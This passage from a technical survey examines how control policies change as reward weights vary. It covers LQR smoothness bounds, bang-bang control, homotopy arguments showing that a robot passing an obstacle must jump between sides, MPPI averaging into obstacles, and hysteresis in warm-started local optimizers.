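An entropy bonus adds nothing to this smoothness. The soft value of an action is still a downward parabola in u, so its exponential is a bell curve with the same peak. The maximum-entropy agent draws its action from this curve, which is centered on −kx with the same k as before. The temperature affects only the curve's standard deviation, which is √(τ/2)/p, or about 0.35 at r = 2 and τ = 1.

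Jadbabaie, Shah and Sinclair (2024), in *Multi-Objective LQR with Linear Scalarization*, prove a theorem for systems with many state variables and random disturbances. Each objective is the long-run average of a quadratic cost xᵀQᵢx + uᵀRᵢu, and the designer's weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. If the weights change by a total of at most ε, and ε is small enough, then every objective changes by at most a constant times ε. A designer can therefore solve the problem on a fine grid of weights without missing any efficient trade-off by much. The theorem also holds when the designer knows the system only approximately, provided the model's errors are of order ε.

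The optimal gain depends on a matrix P, the counterpart of p, which solves a matrix version of p² = p + r. In their proof, Jadbabaie and colleagues write the change in P caused by a change in the weights as the solution of a fixed-point equation, and show that this change is of order ε. They then bound the resulting change in the gain, and from it the change in each objective. Bounding the change in P requires that the controlled system returns to rest, because otherwise the effects of a disturbance would not add up to a finite total.

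The theorem assumes that some linear controller can stabilize the system and that every Qᵢ and Rᵢ is positive definite, so each objective must penalize every direction of the state and the control. The constant in the bound is proportional to

σ²nΓ²⁹ · T⁸/(1 − g²)⁴,

where σ² is the variance of the disturbances and n the number of state variables. The number g, which is below 1, limits how slowly the controlled system returns to rest, and T limits how far it can overshoot first. Γ bounds the sizes of the matrices involved. As g approaches 1, the system approaches instability and the constant grows without limit.

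These constants are too large for a designer to use as numerical predictions. Γ is at least 2 by definition, so Γ²⁹ is above 500 million, and the theorem covers only weight changes smaller than a multiple of Γ⁻¹⁷. Jadbabaie and colleagues write that the dependence is unlikely to be tight. In the lane example, the gain actually falls by only about 1/12 per unit of r near r = 2.

The lane example doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions if x² and u² are separate objectives, since x² depends only on the state and u² only on the control. If x² has weight q and u² has weight 1, the gain for small q is about √q, which has infinite slope at q = 0. Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the total of x² from about 5.5 to about 50, and at q = 0 the vehicle never returns to the center. The map is smooth for every positive q, but no single Lipschitz constant works for all of them.

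### Limits and linear costs in predictive control

Real controls have limits, which the LQR leaves out. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead within those limits, carries out the first action and then plans again. With quadratic costs, each plan is the solution of a quadratic program. *Learning explicit predictive controllers* notes that this solution is unique if the matrix in the quadratic term is positive definite.

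In *The Explicit Linear Quadratic Regulator for Constrained Systems* (2002), Bemporad, Morari and colleagues worked out how the plan depends on the state. As *An introduction to optimization under uncertainty* (2022) summarizes their result, the state space divides into flat-sided regions, and within each region the plan is a linear function of the state plus a constant. The plan is continuous across the borders between regions. *Learning explicit predictive controllers* (2021) derives the same form for the action that the controller carries out.

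These results are for fixed weights and a varying state. When the weights vary instead, the plan is no longer piecewise linear, because the weights change the quadratic term. But the plan is still unique, so it is continuous in the weights.

Action limits can create regions where changing the reward weights does not change the action. Suppose a vehicle at x = 3 can move at most 1 per step and plans one step ahead, choosing its move u to minimize (x + u)² + ru². Without the limit, it would move 3/(1 + r) towards the center. With the limit, it moves 1 for every r up to 2, and less as r rises further. In a longer plan, a limit may fix the first action while later actions still respond to r, so the planned feature totals can change even where the first action does not.

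If the costs are absolute values instead of squares, planning becomes a linear program. Bemporad, Borrelli and Morari (2002) derived the explicit solution for this case in *Model Predictive Control Based on Linear Programming*. The weights now multiply linear costs, so the achievable set has flat faces and corners, and the weight space again divides into cells separated by walls. At x = 3, a vehicle that plans one step ahead with cost |x + u| + r|u| moves 1 when r is below 1 and stays still when r is above 1.

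Suppose the vehicle plans five steps ahead. A move of 1 in the first step lowers |x| at all five later positions, so it reduces the sum of |x| by 5. A move in the second step reduces the sum by 4, and one in the third by 3. The plan therefore contains three moves when r is below 3, two when r is between 3 and 4, one when r is between 4 and 5, and none when r is above 5. But the vehicle carries out only the first move before planning again, and at each new position the first move again reduces the sum by 5. The executed path therefore changes only at r = 5. The vehicle drives all the way to the center for every r below 5 and never moves for any r above 5.

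### Controls that switch between extremes

Some optimal controllers use only the largest and smallest actions available. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) explains when this happens for continuous-time systems whose rate of change is linear in the action a, with a between −1 and 1. The agent receives a reward that depends on the state, minus a penalty c(a) on the action.

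Let s be the amount by which a unit of control raises future reward at a given moment. By Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard condition for optimal control, the best action at that moment maximizes sa − λc(a), where λ is the weight on the control cost. Three common costs give different rules:

| Control cost c(a) | Optimal action |
|---|---|
| none | 1 if s > 0, −1 if s < 0 |
| \|a\|, as for fuel | 1 if s > λ, −1 if s < −λ, 0 in between |
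| a², as for energy | s/(2λ), cut off at 1 and −1 |

Engineers call the first rule bang-bang control and the second bang-off-bang control. Bang-bang control is typical when the agent must reach a target in the shortest time. The bang-bang rule does not determine the action when s is exactly 0, and if s stays at 0 for a while, the optimal action may lie between the extremes.

With the first two costs, the action at a given moment stays the same over a range of weights and then jumps. The path need not do so. Suppose a vehicle must travel a distance of 1, starting and ending at rest, with an acceleration between −1 and 1. The cost is the travel time plus λ times the fuel, where fuel is the total of |a| over time. The optimal vehicle accelerates fully to some speed v, coasts, and then brakes fully. The trip takes v + 1/v and uses 2v of fuel, so the best speed is

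v = 1/√(1 + 2λ).

| λ | Top speed | Time | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 1/2 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 3.33 | 0.67 |

At 0.75 time units into the trip, the action jumps from full acceleration to coasting as λ passes 0.39. At other moments, the same jump occurs at other values of λ, so the switching time varies smoothly with λ, as do the vehicle's position, speed and both feature totals. The pairs of time and fuel form a curved boundary, even though the acceleration is always −1, 0 or 1.

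The smoothness depends on the vehicle's inertia. Suppose the agent sets its speed directly, up to a limit of 1. If fuel is the total of |speed| over time, every trip without detours uses 1 unit, so the agent travels at full speed for every λ, and neither its action nor its path changes with λ. If fuel is instead the total of squared speed over time, the agent travels at full speed up to λ = 1 and at speed 1/√λ beyond that.

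### Learned controllers that use extreme actions

Seyde and colleagues tested how well learned controllers perform using only extreme actions. In four algorithms, including PPO and SAC, they replaced the usual bell-curve policy with one that could set each control only to its minimum or maximum. On simulated tasks such as walking, running and spinning an object, the restricted agents mostly did about as well as the ordinary ones. Six of the eight tasks had no control cost, so the theory predicts this result. The ordinary agents also tended towards extreme actions after training. When they had to swing up and balance a pole on a cart, a task that penalizes control, they used extreme actions for the swing and actions near zero for balancing.

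Adding a penalty on squared actions made the ordinary agents' actions smaller and smoother. On tasks where rewards were rare, however, agents with the penalty learned to avoid it and never found the reward, while agents restricted to extreme actions still solved the tasks. Changing a reward weight can therefore abruptly change learned behavior even where the exact optimum would change gradually.

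In a later test, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *Growing Q-Networks*, subtracted 0.1 or 0.5 times the sum of squared actions from the reward. Their agents started with two values for each control and gained finer ones during training. The heavier penalty made control noticeably smoother, with only a small loss on the original reward. This fits the rule for squared costs, but three penalty settings, including zero, are too few to show whether behavior changes gradually between them. On a simulated robot arm whose actions set velocities, the agents did well only once they had finer actions. Seyde and colleagues explain that a system controlled through its acceleration filters abrupt actions more than one controlled through its velocity.

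Extreme actions in a trained agent do not prove that the reward calls for them. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, trained PPO to walk with a simulated pair of legs driven by 80 muscles. The policy drew each action from an unbounded bell curve and then squashed it into the allowed range. With the same reward in every case, they varied only the entropy bonus:

| Entropy bonus | Share of actions within 5% of a limit |
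|---|---|
| on the action before squashing | 71% |
| none | 30% |
| on the action after squashing | 19% |

When entropy is measured before squashing, a wider bell curve always has more of it, so the bonus spreads the actions out and squashing piles many of them up near the limits. When entropy is measured after squashing, actions crowded at a limit have little of it, so the bonus also pulls the center of the curve inwards. The figures are averages over three training runs. He and colleagues found the same ordering of the policies' centers in a second task, making a simulated dog stand.

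The choice of algorithm also affects how often control values come close to their limit. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two algorithms that learn to reach goals. When a simulated humanoid had to cross a maze, 0.7% of one algorithm's control values were above 95% of the limit, compared with 92.3% of the other's. If the optimum is unique, at most one of these figures can reflect it.

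Where extreme actions are optimal, the learner still has to time the switches between them. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) examines such a task, where ordinary SAC already used actions of up to about 97% of the limit. Modifying SAC to push actions harder towards the limits raised the share of extreme actions in a toy problem but lowered the return, because the stronger push also resisted switching. The vehicle example has the same structure, since λ affects only when the vehicle switches.

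### Averaging over start states

Jumps can also disappear from the average behavior when the wall lies at a different weight for each starting point. Suppose a traveller starts at a random position x between 0 and 1, with every position equally likely. The left route has length 11 − 2x and risk 4, and the right route still has length 14 and risk 2. The wall is then at

w = 1.5 + x.

Each traveller switches abruptly from left to right at the wall for their own starting point. The share of travellers who go left is 1 up to w = 1.5, then falls as 2.5 − w until it reaches 0 at w = 2.5, where it stays. This share matches the response of the sparse traveller with τ = 1, although no traveller here randomizes.

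The action and path from each starting point still jump as w changes, and only the averages over starting points are continuous. For example, expected risk falls from 4 to 2 at a rate of 2 per unit of w. If c = w − 1.5 is the share who go right, the expected length is 10 + 3c + c² and the expected risk is 4 − 2c, which together trace a curve. Each starting point contributes a straight segment between its two routes, and averaging these segments produces a curved boundary because their slopes differ. The curve ends in two corners, which is why the averages stay constant when w is below 1.5 or above 2.5.

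The response is steeper when the walls lie closer together. If x varied only between 0.5 and 0.6, all the walls would lie between 2 and 2.1, and the share going left would fall ten times as fast. If half of the travellers had their wall at exactly 2, the share would still drop by half at that point. With ten equally likely starting points spread evenly over the range, the share would fall in ten steps of 0.1, because finitely many starting points again give a polytope. Random events during a trip can smooth the averages in the same way if they spread out the positions from which the agent chooses.

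Averaging over slightly different weights has a similar effect and needs no assumption about the walls. *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited* (2016) shows that, for any closed and bounded set, the optimal value is differentiable except on a set of weights with zero volume. Jumps can occur only on that set, so a weight vector drawn at random from a ball around w almost never lands on a wall. Abernethy and colleagues use a standard bound, which states that the average optimal point over a ball of radius ρ is Lipschitz in w with constant L√k/ρ, where k is the number of weights and L is the largest distance of any achievable point from the origin. In the original route example, if the travellers' weights on risk are spread evenly between w − 0.5 and w + 0.5, the share going left again falls from 1 at w = 1.5 to 0 at w = 2.5, although every traveller has the same wall at 2.

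## Passing left or right of an obstacle

In the last example, the share of travellers on each route changes gradually even though each traveller switches abruptly. For a robot that must pass an obstacle in the plane, topology makes an abrupt switch unavoidable under fairly weak conditions.

### The connectedness argument

A robot drives from a fixed start to a fixed goal, with a round obstacle between them. A planner takes the reward weights and returns a path. The argument has four premises:

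1. A designer can move gradually from any allowed weight vector to any other without leaving the allowed set.
2. For every weight vector, the planner returns one path from the start to the goal that does not touch the obstacle.
3. Nobody can gradually deform a path on the left of the obstacle into one on the right without touching the obstacle or moving an endpoint.
4. The planner passes left for some weights and right for others.

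The path therefore cannot depend continuously on the weights. If it did, moving the weights gradually from a "left" vector to a "right" one would deform a left path into a right path, which the third premise rules out. None of the premises requires the path to be optimal, so the conclusion holds for exact optimizers, heuristics and neural networks.

The third premise can be proved using the winding angle, the total angle through which the line from the obstacle's center to the robot turns during the trip. If the start is due west of the obstacle and the goal due east, this line turns 180° clockwise on a path that passes to the north and 180° counterclockwise on one that passes to the south. Extra loops add whole turns, so with fixed endpoints the possible winding angles are 360° apart. Gradually deforming a path without crossing the obstacle cannot make its winding angle jump between these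 values, so the angle stays the same. The left and right paths therefore belong to different homotopy classes, sets of paths with the same endpoints that can be deformed into one another without crossing an obstacle.

With several obstacles, two paths can pass each obstacle on the same side and still belong to different classes, as *Customize Harmonic Potential Fields via Hybrid Optimization over Homotopic Paths* (Wang, Guo and Guo, 2025) illustrates. The argument requires only that paths with different winding angles belong to different classes.

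The jump is at least as wide as the obstacle. If one robot takes a left path and another takes a right path, both leaving at the same time, they must be at least 2r apart at some moment, where r is the obstacle's radius. Each robot is always at least r from the obstacle's center, so if the two were always less than 2r apart, the straight segment between them would never contain the center. Sliding every point of the left path along its segment would then turn it into the right path without crossing the center, so both paths would have the same winding angle, which they do not. If a designer moves from "left" weights to "right" weights in tiny steps, the robot must switch sides in one of them. If the obstacle is two metres wide, that step shifts the robot's position by at least two metres at some point in the trip.

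### What happens when a premise fails

The fourth premise fails if one side is better for every allowed weight vector. The weights may then shift the path gradually without changing its side. The premise can also fail if the solver cannot cross from one side to the other. *Stochastic Optimal Control for Modeling Reaching Movements in the Presence of Obstacles* (Singh, Berman and Nisky, 2017) uses a separate starting guess for each side for this reason.

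The second premise fails for a randomized planner, because its distribution over paths can change gradually as the reward weights change. But as with the traveller's two routes, the path for a fixed random draw still jumps if that draw leads left for some weights and right for others.

If the reward only penalizes contact with the obstacle, paths through the obstacle connect the two sides. Let u be the robot's sideways distance from the obstacle's center as it passes, positive on the right. The robot pays u²/2 for the detour and h exp(−u²/2) for coming close, and earns wu for keeping right. When h is at most 1, the total cost is convex, and the best u moves continuously through 0 as w changes sign. When h is above 1, there are two best distances at w = 0,

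u = ±√(2 log h),

and the optimum jumps from one to the other. At h = 2 the distances are ±1.18. A penalty weak enough to remove the jump therefore also makes it optimal, at w = 0, to drive straight through the center of the obstacle.

A left path can also be changed continuously into a right path if the robot may finish anywhere, because the path can shrink back to the start and grow out again on the right. This is also possible if the robot must finish on a circle around both the obstacle and the start, since the endpoint can move around the circle. It is not possible with a straight finish line behind the obstacle, because the endpoint cannot go around the obstacle without leaving the line.

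Even then, the planner may have to jump for another reason. Suppose the weights determine where on the circle the robot finishes, and the designer moves this point once around the circle. If the path changed continuously, its winding angle would have changed by 360° when the weights returned to their original values. But the planner returns only one path for given weights, so it must jump somewhere along the way.

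In three dimensions, a drone can pass over a ball, so paths on the left and right belong to the same class. Let w₁ reward passing on the right and w₂ reward passing above, so that the best path passes the ball in the direction (w₁, w₂). With w₂ fixed at 0.1, raising w₁ from −1 to 1 moves the path continuously from the left, over the top, to the right. This direction turns by about 169° in total, including 90° while w₁ is between −0.1 and 0.1. With w₂ = 0, the path jumps from left to right at w₁ = 0. A third dimension therefore allows a continuous response but doesn't guarantee one. If the obstacle is a column from floor to ceiling, the drone can't pass over it, and the planar argument applies again.

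### A potential field whose path seems to change continuously

Wang and colleagues describe what looks like a counterexample. Their robot moves downhill on a surface that falls towards the goal and rises towards each obstacle. After a transformation that shrinks every obstacle to a point Pᵢ, the height at position q is

w_g log|q − q_g|² − Σ wᵢ log|q − Pᵢ|²,

where q_g is the goal and all the weights are positive. These weights shape the surface directly instead of multiplying features in a reward, but the connectedness argument covers them too. Wang and colleagues prove that, if w_g is at least 1 more than the sum of the other weights, the robot reaches the goal from almost every starting point without touching an obstacle. They also remark that the path is continuous in the weights although its homotopy class changes.

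For complete paths between fixed endpoints, this is impossible, since a continuous change would be a deformation of one path into the other. The explanation is that "almost every" allows exceptions. The surface has saddle points, where the pull of the goal and the push of the obstacles cancel. A few paths lead exactly into a saddle, and a robot on one keeps slowing down and never reaches the goal. When changing the weights moves the path from one side of an obstacle to the other, the path at the critical weight runs into a saddle, so the planner returns no path to the goal and the second premise fails.

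For example, with an obstacle of weight 1 at the origin and a goal of weight 3 at (2, 0), the saddle is at (−1, 0), on the far side of the obstacle from the goal. Near the saddle, the robot's distance from the horizontal axis grows like exp(4t/3), so a robot that arrives ten times closer to the axis takes about 1.7 time units longer to leave on one side or the other. If there is a second obstacle off to one side, changing its weight can push the path across the saddle.

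The remark is correct in the sense that the robot's position at any fixed time t is a continuous function of the weights. But the complete path still changes discontinuously at the critical value, even though the left and right paths separate later as the weights get closer to it.

Wang and colleagues also observed these jumps in a simulated workspace with six groups of obstacles. They adjusted the weights by gradient descent until the path passed each group on a prescribed side, and tracked the path's smallest distance from each group, with a sign for the side. These signed distances jumped at steps 79, 127, 302 and 732, when the path came near saddle points, and by the end four of the six signs had changed. In a separate comparison, adjusting only the weights produced paths in eight homotopy classes.

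### The average of two good actions

A deterministic planner can respond smoothly if it averages its options, but the average may be worse than any of them. Let an agent choose one number u and earn

−(u² − 1)² + wu.

At w = 0, this return has equal peaks at u = −1 and u = 1 and dips to −1 at u = 0. If u is again a sideways position, the peaks correspond to passing left and right, and u = 0 means heading straight for the obstacle. The hard-optimal action is about −1 + w/8 for small negative w and 1 + w/8 for small positive w, so it changes gradually on each side of w = 0 but jumps from −1 to 1 there. In the space of feature expectations, this jump crosses a flat face of the achievable set, the segment between the two peaks' features.

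A Boltzmann agent draws u from a density proportional to exp(return/τ), which varies smoothly with w. By the covariance formula for soft policies, the mean of u rises at the rate Var(u)/τ. At w = 0 and small τ, half of the probability lies near each peak, so the variance is close to 1 and the slope is about 1/τ. At τ = 0.1 the slope is 9.7, and the mean behaves as follows:

| w | Best action | Best return | Mean action | Return of the mean action |
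|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | −1.01 | 0.05 | −0.45 | −0.61 |
| 0 | −1 or 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.61 |
| 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.75 | −0.12 |
| 0.20 | 1.02 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.19 |

At w = 0, an action drawn from the density has an average return of about −0.05, while the mean action has a return of −1, the lowest between the two peaks. Lowering the temperature narrows the range of weights for which the mean is a bad action. It cannot eliminate this range, because the mean moves continuously from near −1 to near 1 and must pass through 0. This is the connectedness argument in reverse: a planner that returns one path, varies continuously and uses both sides must hit the obstacle for some weights. (Neural networks that average two good actions can fail in the same way.)

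### Planners that execute an average

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a form of model predictive control that is popular in robotics, computes this kind of average. It draws random variations uᵢ of its current plan, simulates the cost J(uᵢ) of each, and replaces the plan with

Σ uᵢ exp(−J(uᵢ)/τ) / Σ exp(−J(uᵢ)/τ).

In the survey *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference*, Honda (2025) notes that these inference-based planners often execute the mean of their distribution over plans. Honda warns that averaging over separate modes can steer a robot into an obstacle.

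Patrick and Bakolas's *Path Integral Control with Rollout Clustering and Dynamic Obstacles* (2024) gives multiple examples in which the weighted average of the simulated trajectories is unsafe. *Stein Variational Guided Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2023) describes the same failure for fast vehicles, where fitting a bell curve across several good options can produce an "optimized" trajectory that collides. In an example from Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab's *Generalized Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Expectation—Maximization* (2026), ordinary MPPI averages the left and right paths and keeps driving towards the obstacle.

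MPPI stays in the middle only if it samples widely enough. Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab show that, close to a solution, each update multiplies the remaining error by a factor determined by the covariances of the samples before and after reweighting. In the double-peak example with w = 0 and τ = 0.1, the reweighted samples have a variance a little below 1. If the planner samples with a standard deviation of 2 (a variance of 4), each update shrinks the plan's distance from u = 0 to about a quarter, so the planner settles on the worst action between the peaks. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the distance grows about 3.5-fold per update at first, so the planner moves to one side and stays there, as a local optimizer would. These factors apply when there are enough samples to compute the averages exactly.

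The proposed remedies keep the left and right options separate. Patrick and Bakolas group the simulated trajectories into clusters, which makes an unsafe average less likely. *Stein Variational Guided Model Predictive Path Integral Control* targets a single mode and fits a bell curve only to that mode. Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab replace the single bell curve with a mixture that can represent both sides. Any such planner that always avoids the obstacle and uses both sides must jump as the weights change, by the connectedness argument.

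### Noise can make it optimal to wait

Honda traces these planners back to Kappen (2005), *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*. Kappen studied agents with noisy movements and found that aiming between two targets can be the best action.

In his example, a particle moves forward at constant speed towards a wall with two very narrow openings at x = −1 and x = 1. The agent steers its sideways position x and pays Ru²/2 per unit of time for steering at speed u, while noise adds a variance of ν per unit of time. If the wall is T time units away, the optimal control is

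u = (tanh(x/(νT)) − x) / T.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth function that rises from −1 to 1. Here its value is the average position of the two openings, weighted by how likely the controlled particle is to end up at each. Without noise, this average becomes −1 or 1, and the particle heads straight for the nearer opening.

The critical time is T = 1/ν. When more time than this remains, the control pushes the particle back towards x = 0. When less remains, x = 0 becomes unstable and the agent steers for one of the openings. For ν = 1 and a particle at x = 0.5, the controls are:

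| Time left, T | Optimal control with noise | Optimal control without noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Far from the wall, the noise may well carry the particle to either opening, so steering early towards one could be wasted effort. Kappen calls the change at T = 1/ν symmetry breaking, a physics term for a system settling into one of several equivalent states.

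Kappen varies the position and the time, but his derivation extends easily to a reward weight. If the agent earns w for using the opening at 1 and loses w for using the one at −1, the control becomes

u = (tanh(x/(νT) + w/(νR)) − x) / T.

This is a smooth function of w for any positive noise and any time before the particle reaches the wall. At x = 0, its slope at w = 0 is 1/(νRT), which grows without bound as the noise goes to zero. Noise in the environment thus smooths the optimal action much as an entropy bonus smooths a policy, although this agent does not randomize and each particle still passes through only one opening.

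With little noise, the response is technically smooth but can be very steep. In another of Kappen's examples, a drunken spider can walk home over a narrow bridge or around a lake. At ν = 0.001, the optimal control changes so sharply at one starting position that he describes the change as discontinuous. At ν = 0.1, the spider would almost certainly fall off the bridge, so the best plan is to walk around the lake, well away from its edge.

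Kappen's result does not justify averaging in every planner, because his temperature, νR, comes from the real noise and the penalty on steering, whereas in MPPI a designer can tune it. Suppose a robot uses Kappen's formula with ν = 1 but meets no noise, and is 0.01 from the middle at T = 1. When 0.2 time units remain, it is still within 0.1 of the middle and needs an average speed of about 4.5 to reach an opening. If it had steered directly for the nearer opening from T = 1, it would have needed a speed of only 0.99. A robot that cannot average 4.5 over the remaining time would hit the wall between the openings.

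### Probabilities for each side and for the paths within it

People who walk towards each other also have to choose a side. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues (2016), in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this choice separately from the exact paths that people take. They first assign a probability to each homotopy class ψ of the joint movements of everyone involved, and then a probability density to the trajectories x within each class:

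P(ψ) ∝ exp(−θ_hom · f_hom(ψ)), and p(x|ψ) ∝ exp(−θ · f(x)).

The features f(x) measure travel time, speed, acceleration and closeness to obstacles and other people. The features f_hom(ψ) include the side on which people pass each other, whether someone walks through a group, and the cost of the best trajectory in the class. Kretzschmar and colleagues learn the weights on both sets of features by matching the model's average features to those of recorded pedestrians, as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

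Their sampling algorithm explores trajectories in small random moves, so it would rarely cross the improbable region between two classes, where people nearly collide. They therefore start a separate sampling run in each class. Separating the classes also prevents duplicates from shifting the choice of side, because a class does not become more probable merely by containing more near-optimal trajectories.

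The probability of passing on a given side changes continuously with the weights, but it can have kinks where a different trajectory becomes the best in its class. Boltzmann policies that use hard-optimal action values can have similar kinks.

Kretzschmar and colleagues tested the model on an hour of recordings of four people repeatedly crossing paths in a room and 12 minutes of recordings of pedestrians at a hotel entrance. In five-fold cross-validation, the model predicted positions more accurately than a collision-avoidance rule, a model that treats pedestrians as if forces pushed them, and the group's earlier method. The earlier method represented each homotopy class by its most likely trajectory, and gave too much probability to unlikely classes.

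Ten people also judged whether animated trajectories came from humans or from an algorithm. They labeled as human 79% of the real trajectories, 68% of those from the new model, 40% of those from the earlier method and 35% of those from the force model. These tests support the model as a description of pedestrians at fixed weights, but they do not measure how its predictions change with the weights.

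When Kretzschmar and colleagues used the model to steer a robotic wheelchair, they got the best results by having it follow the most likely trajectory in the most likely class. Sampling new trajectories was too slow for a robot that replans five times a second. Because this rule removes the randomness, the wheelchair's path can jump even though the probabilities behind it change gradually. In one test, the wheelchair switched sides when a pedestrian insisted on the side it had planned to use. In another, each candidate trajectory was scored partly on how closely it matched the direction of the user's joystick. When the user pushed the joystick to the left in front of an obstacle, the left-hand trajectory scored best, and the wheelchair took it.

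## Local trajectory optimizers and their dependence on the starting guess

The robotic wheelchair compared candidate trajectories from several homotopy classes, but many planners start from a single guess and improve it until it is locally optimal, meaning that no small change raises the return. In *Combining Homotopy Methods and Numerical Optimal Control to Solve Motion Planning Problems*, Bergman and Axehill (2017) outline the loop that these local optimizers share: compute a direction in which to change the plan, choose a step size, take the step, and repeat. They add that these methods are sensitive to the starting guess, especially around obstacles. The reward weights determine which plans are locally optimal, and the starting guess and solver then determine which one the robot gets.

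### How a local optimum moves with the weights

Let ξ be a plan made up of n adjustable numbers, such as the steering angle at each step, with return w · φ(ξ) and smooth features. If no limit on the plan is active, the gradient of the return at a local optimum is zero:

J(ξ)ᵀw = 0,

where row i of the matrix J is the gradient of feature i. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the return. The optimum is non-degenerate if H is negative definite, so that the return curves downward in every direction. The implicit function theorem then guarantees that, for every weight vector close enough to w, there is exactly one such optimum near the original one, and that it is a differentiable function of the weights. If the weights change by dw and the plan by dξ, the gradient stays at zero only if H dξ + Jᵀdw = 0. This gives

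dξ/dw = −H⁻¹Jᵀ.

A given change in the weights moves the plan further when the peak is flatter. Multiplying all the weights by the same number does not move the plan, because Jᵀw = 0.

The features change at the rate dφ/dw = −JH⁻¹Jᵀ, which is the covariance formula for soft policies restricted to one peak. At a low temperature τ, a Boltzmann agent that stays near one peak samples its plans from an approximately Gaussian distribution with covariance −τH⁻¹. Its features then have covariance −τJH⁻¹Jᵀ, and dividing by τ gives dφ/dw.

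*Lectures on Parametric Optimization* (Still, 2018) proves the general theorem and shows that the optimal value has one more continuous derivative than the plan. It also shows that a plan subject to limits remains differentiable if the gradients of the active limits are linearly independent, relaxing any active limit would raise the return, and the return curves downward in the directions that the limits leave free. If there are as many active limits as numbers in the plan, no free direction remains. Reward weights do not affect the limits, so small changes in the weights leave the plan unchanged, and the map has a flat region.

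### Where a local optimum disappears

In the double-peak example, the return is −(u² − 1)² + wu, with a left peak near u = −1 and a right peak near u = 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = 4u³ − 4u. The second derivative is 4 − 12u², so each optimum moves at the rate

du/dw = 1/(12u² − 4).

Suppose a designer slowly raises w from 0 while a planner starts each search from its previous solution, called a warm start. The left optimum moves to the right, slowly at first and then faster. When w reaches 8/(3√3), or about 1.54, the optimum is at u = −1/√3, or about −0.58, and the second derivative there is zero. At that point the left peak merges with the dip between the peaks and both disappear.

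| w | Warm-started action, w rising | Its slope du/dw | Best action | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.13 | −1 or 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.93 | 0.16 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | −0.84 | 0.23 | 1.11 | 1.98 |
| 1.5 | −0.65 | 0.92 | 1.15 | 2.93 |
| 1.6 | 1.16 | 0.08 | 1.16 | 0 |

Such a point is a fold. *Computation of maximal turning points by a variational approach* (2014) defines it as a point on a smooth curve of solutions where the parameter stops rising and starts falling, or the reverse. Here the curve w = 4u³ − 4u turns back at w = 1.54, and the planner can't follow it any further, so its action jumps from −0.58 to 1.15 and its return rises from −1.33 to 1.67.

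If the designer then lowers w, the planner stays on the right until w = −1.54, where it jumps from 0.58 to −1.15. Between −1.54 and 1.54, the planner's side depends on whether w entered that range from above or below, an effect called hysteresis. A warm-started local optimizer switches sides only when its current optimum disappears, whereas a global optimizer switches at w = 0, where both sides earn the same return. Catastrophe theory, which studies such jumps, calls the local optimizer's rule the delay convention and the global optimizer's rule the Maxwell convention.

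The warm-started planner also chooses actions between −1 and −0.58, which are not globally optimal for any w. Choosing such actions can be useful. De Weer and Deckers (2026) point out in *Mapping locally nondominated curves in multiobjective topology optimization of compliance and volume* that following local optima as the weights change can reach trade-offs that exactly optimizing a weighted sum misses.

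### Going around the jump

With a second adjustable weight, the folds form a curve. Let the return be −u⁴ + bu² + wu, which at b = 2 is the double-peak example apart from a constant. Two optima exist only if

|w| < 0.5443 b^(3/2),

a formula given in a column from the American Mathematical Society on this landscape, the cusp catastrophe. At b = 2 the limit is 1.54, and it shrinks to zero as b does.

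Under exact optimization, the wall between left and right is the half-line w = 0, b > 0, which ends at b = 0. According to *Perestroikas of Shocks and Singularities of Minimum Functions*, walls with such free ends are typical of smooth problems with enough parameters. In a problem with finitely many policies, a wall ends only where it meets other walls.

A designer can therefore avoid the jump by changing b as well as w. At b = 2 and w = −2, only the left optimum exists. Lowering b to −1, raising w to 2 and then raising b back to 2 moves the action continuously from −1.19 to 1.19. The action passes through 0 on the way, which for a robot means heading straight for the obstacle.

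### Limits and symmetry

Researchers in parametric optimization, the study of how optima depend on parameters, distinguish five types of stationary point in typical one-parameter problems. Three are non-degenerate points, folds, and releases, where an active limit is about to stop constraining the plan. At the other two, the gradients of the active limits become linearly dependent. Changing only the reward weights leaves the limits as they are, and a typical fixed set of limits has no such dependence, so a designer needs to worry mainly about folds and releases.

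Release from a limit may cause only a kink, as it did for the agent with squared costs that had to keep u at or below 0.5, or it may cause a jump. Suppose the agent with two peaks cannot go below u = −0.4 and starts at that limit. It stays there for every w up to 1.34, because moving right would at first lower the return. Beyond 1.34, moving right raises the return all the way to the right-hand peak, so the agent jumps to u = 1.14.

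*Parametric Optimization* (Guddat, Guerra Vazquez and Jongen, 1990) studies algorithms that follow a curve of local minimizers as a parameter changes. It proposes jumping from one connected piece of the set of local minimizers to another.

Solutions to symmetric problems can jump in another way, which De Weer and Deckers observed when optimizing the shape of a cantilever. They traded off the amount of material against flexibility by changing a limit on one of them in small steps, starting each search from the previous design. Their method imposes a minimum size on details, so a hole in the structure cannot shrink gradually to nothing. As a result, no gradual change connects designs with different numbers of holes, much like paths on different sides of an obstacle.

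Some of De Weer and Deckers's curves also contained jumps, which they attribute to a subcritical pitchfork bifurcation, where a symmetric design stops being locally optimal and there is no slightly asymmetric optimum nearby. The robot penalized for coming close to an obstacle had a gentler pitchfork, because its two best distances moved away from the middle gradually. De Weer and Deckers varied a limit instead of reward weights, but a warm-started planner with a symmetric reward can lose its optimum in the same way.

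### Starting every search from the same guess

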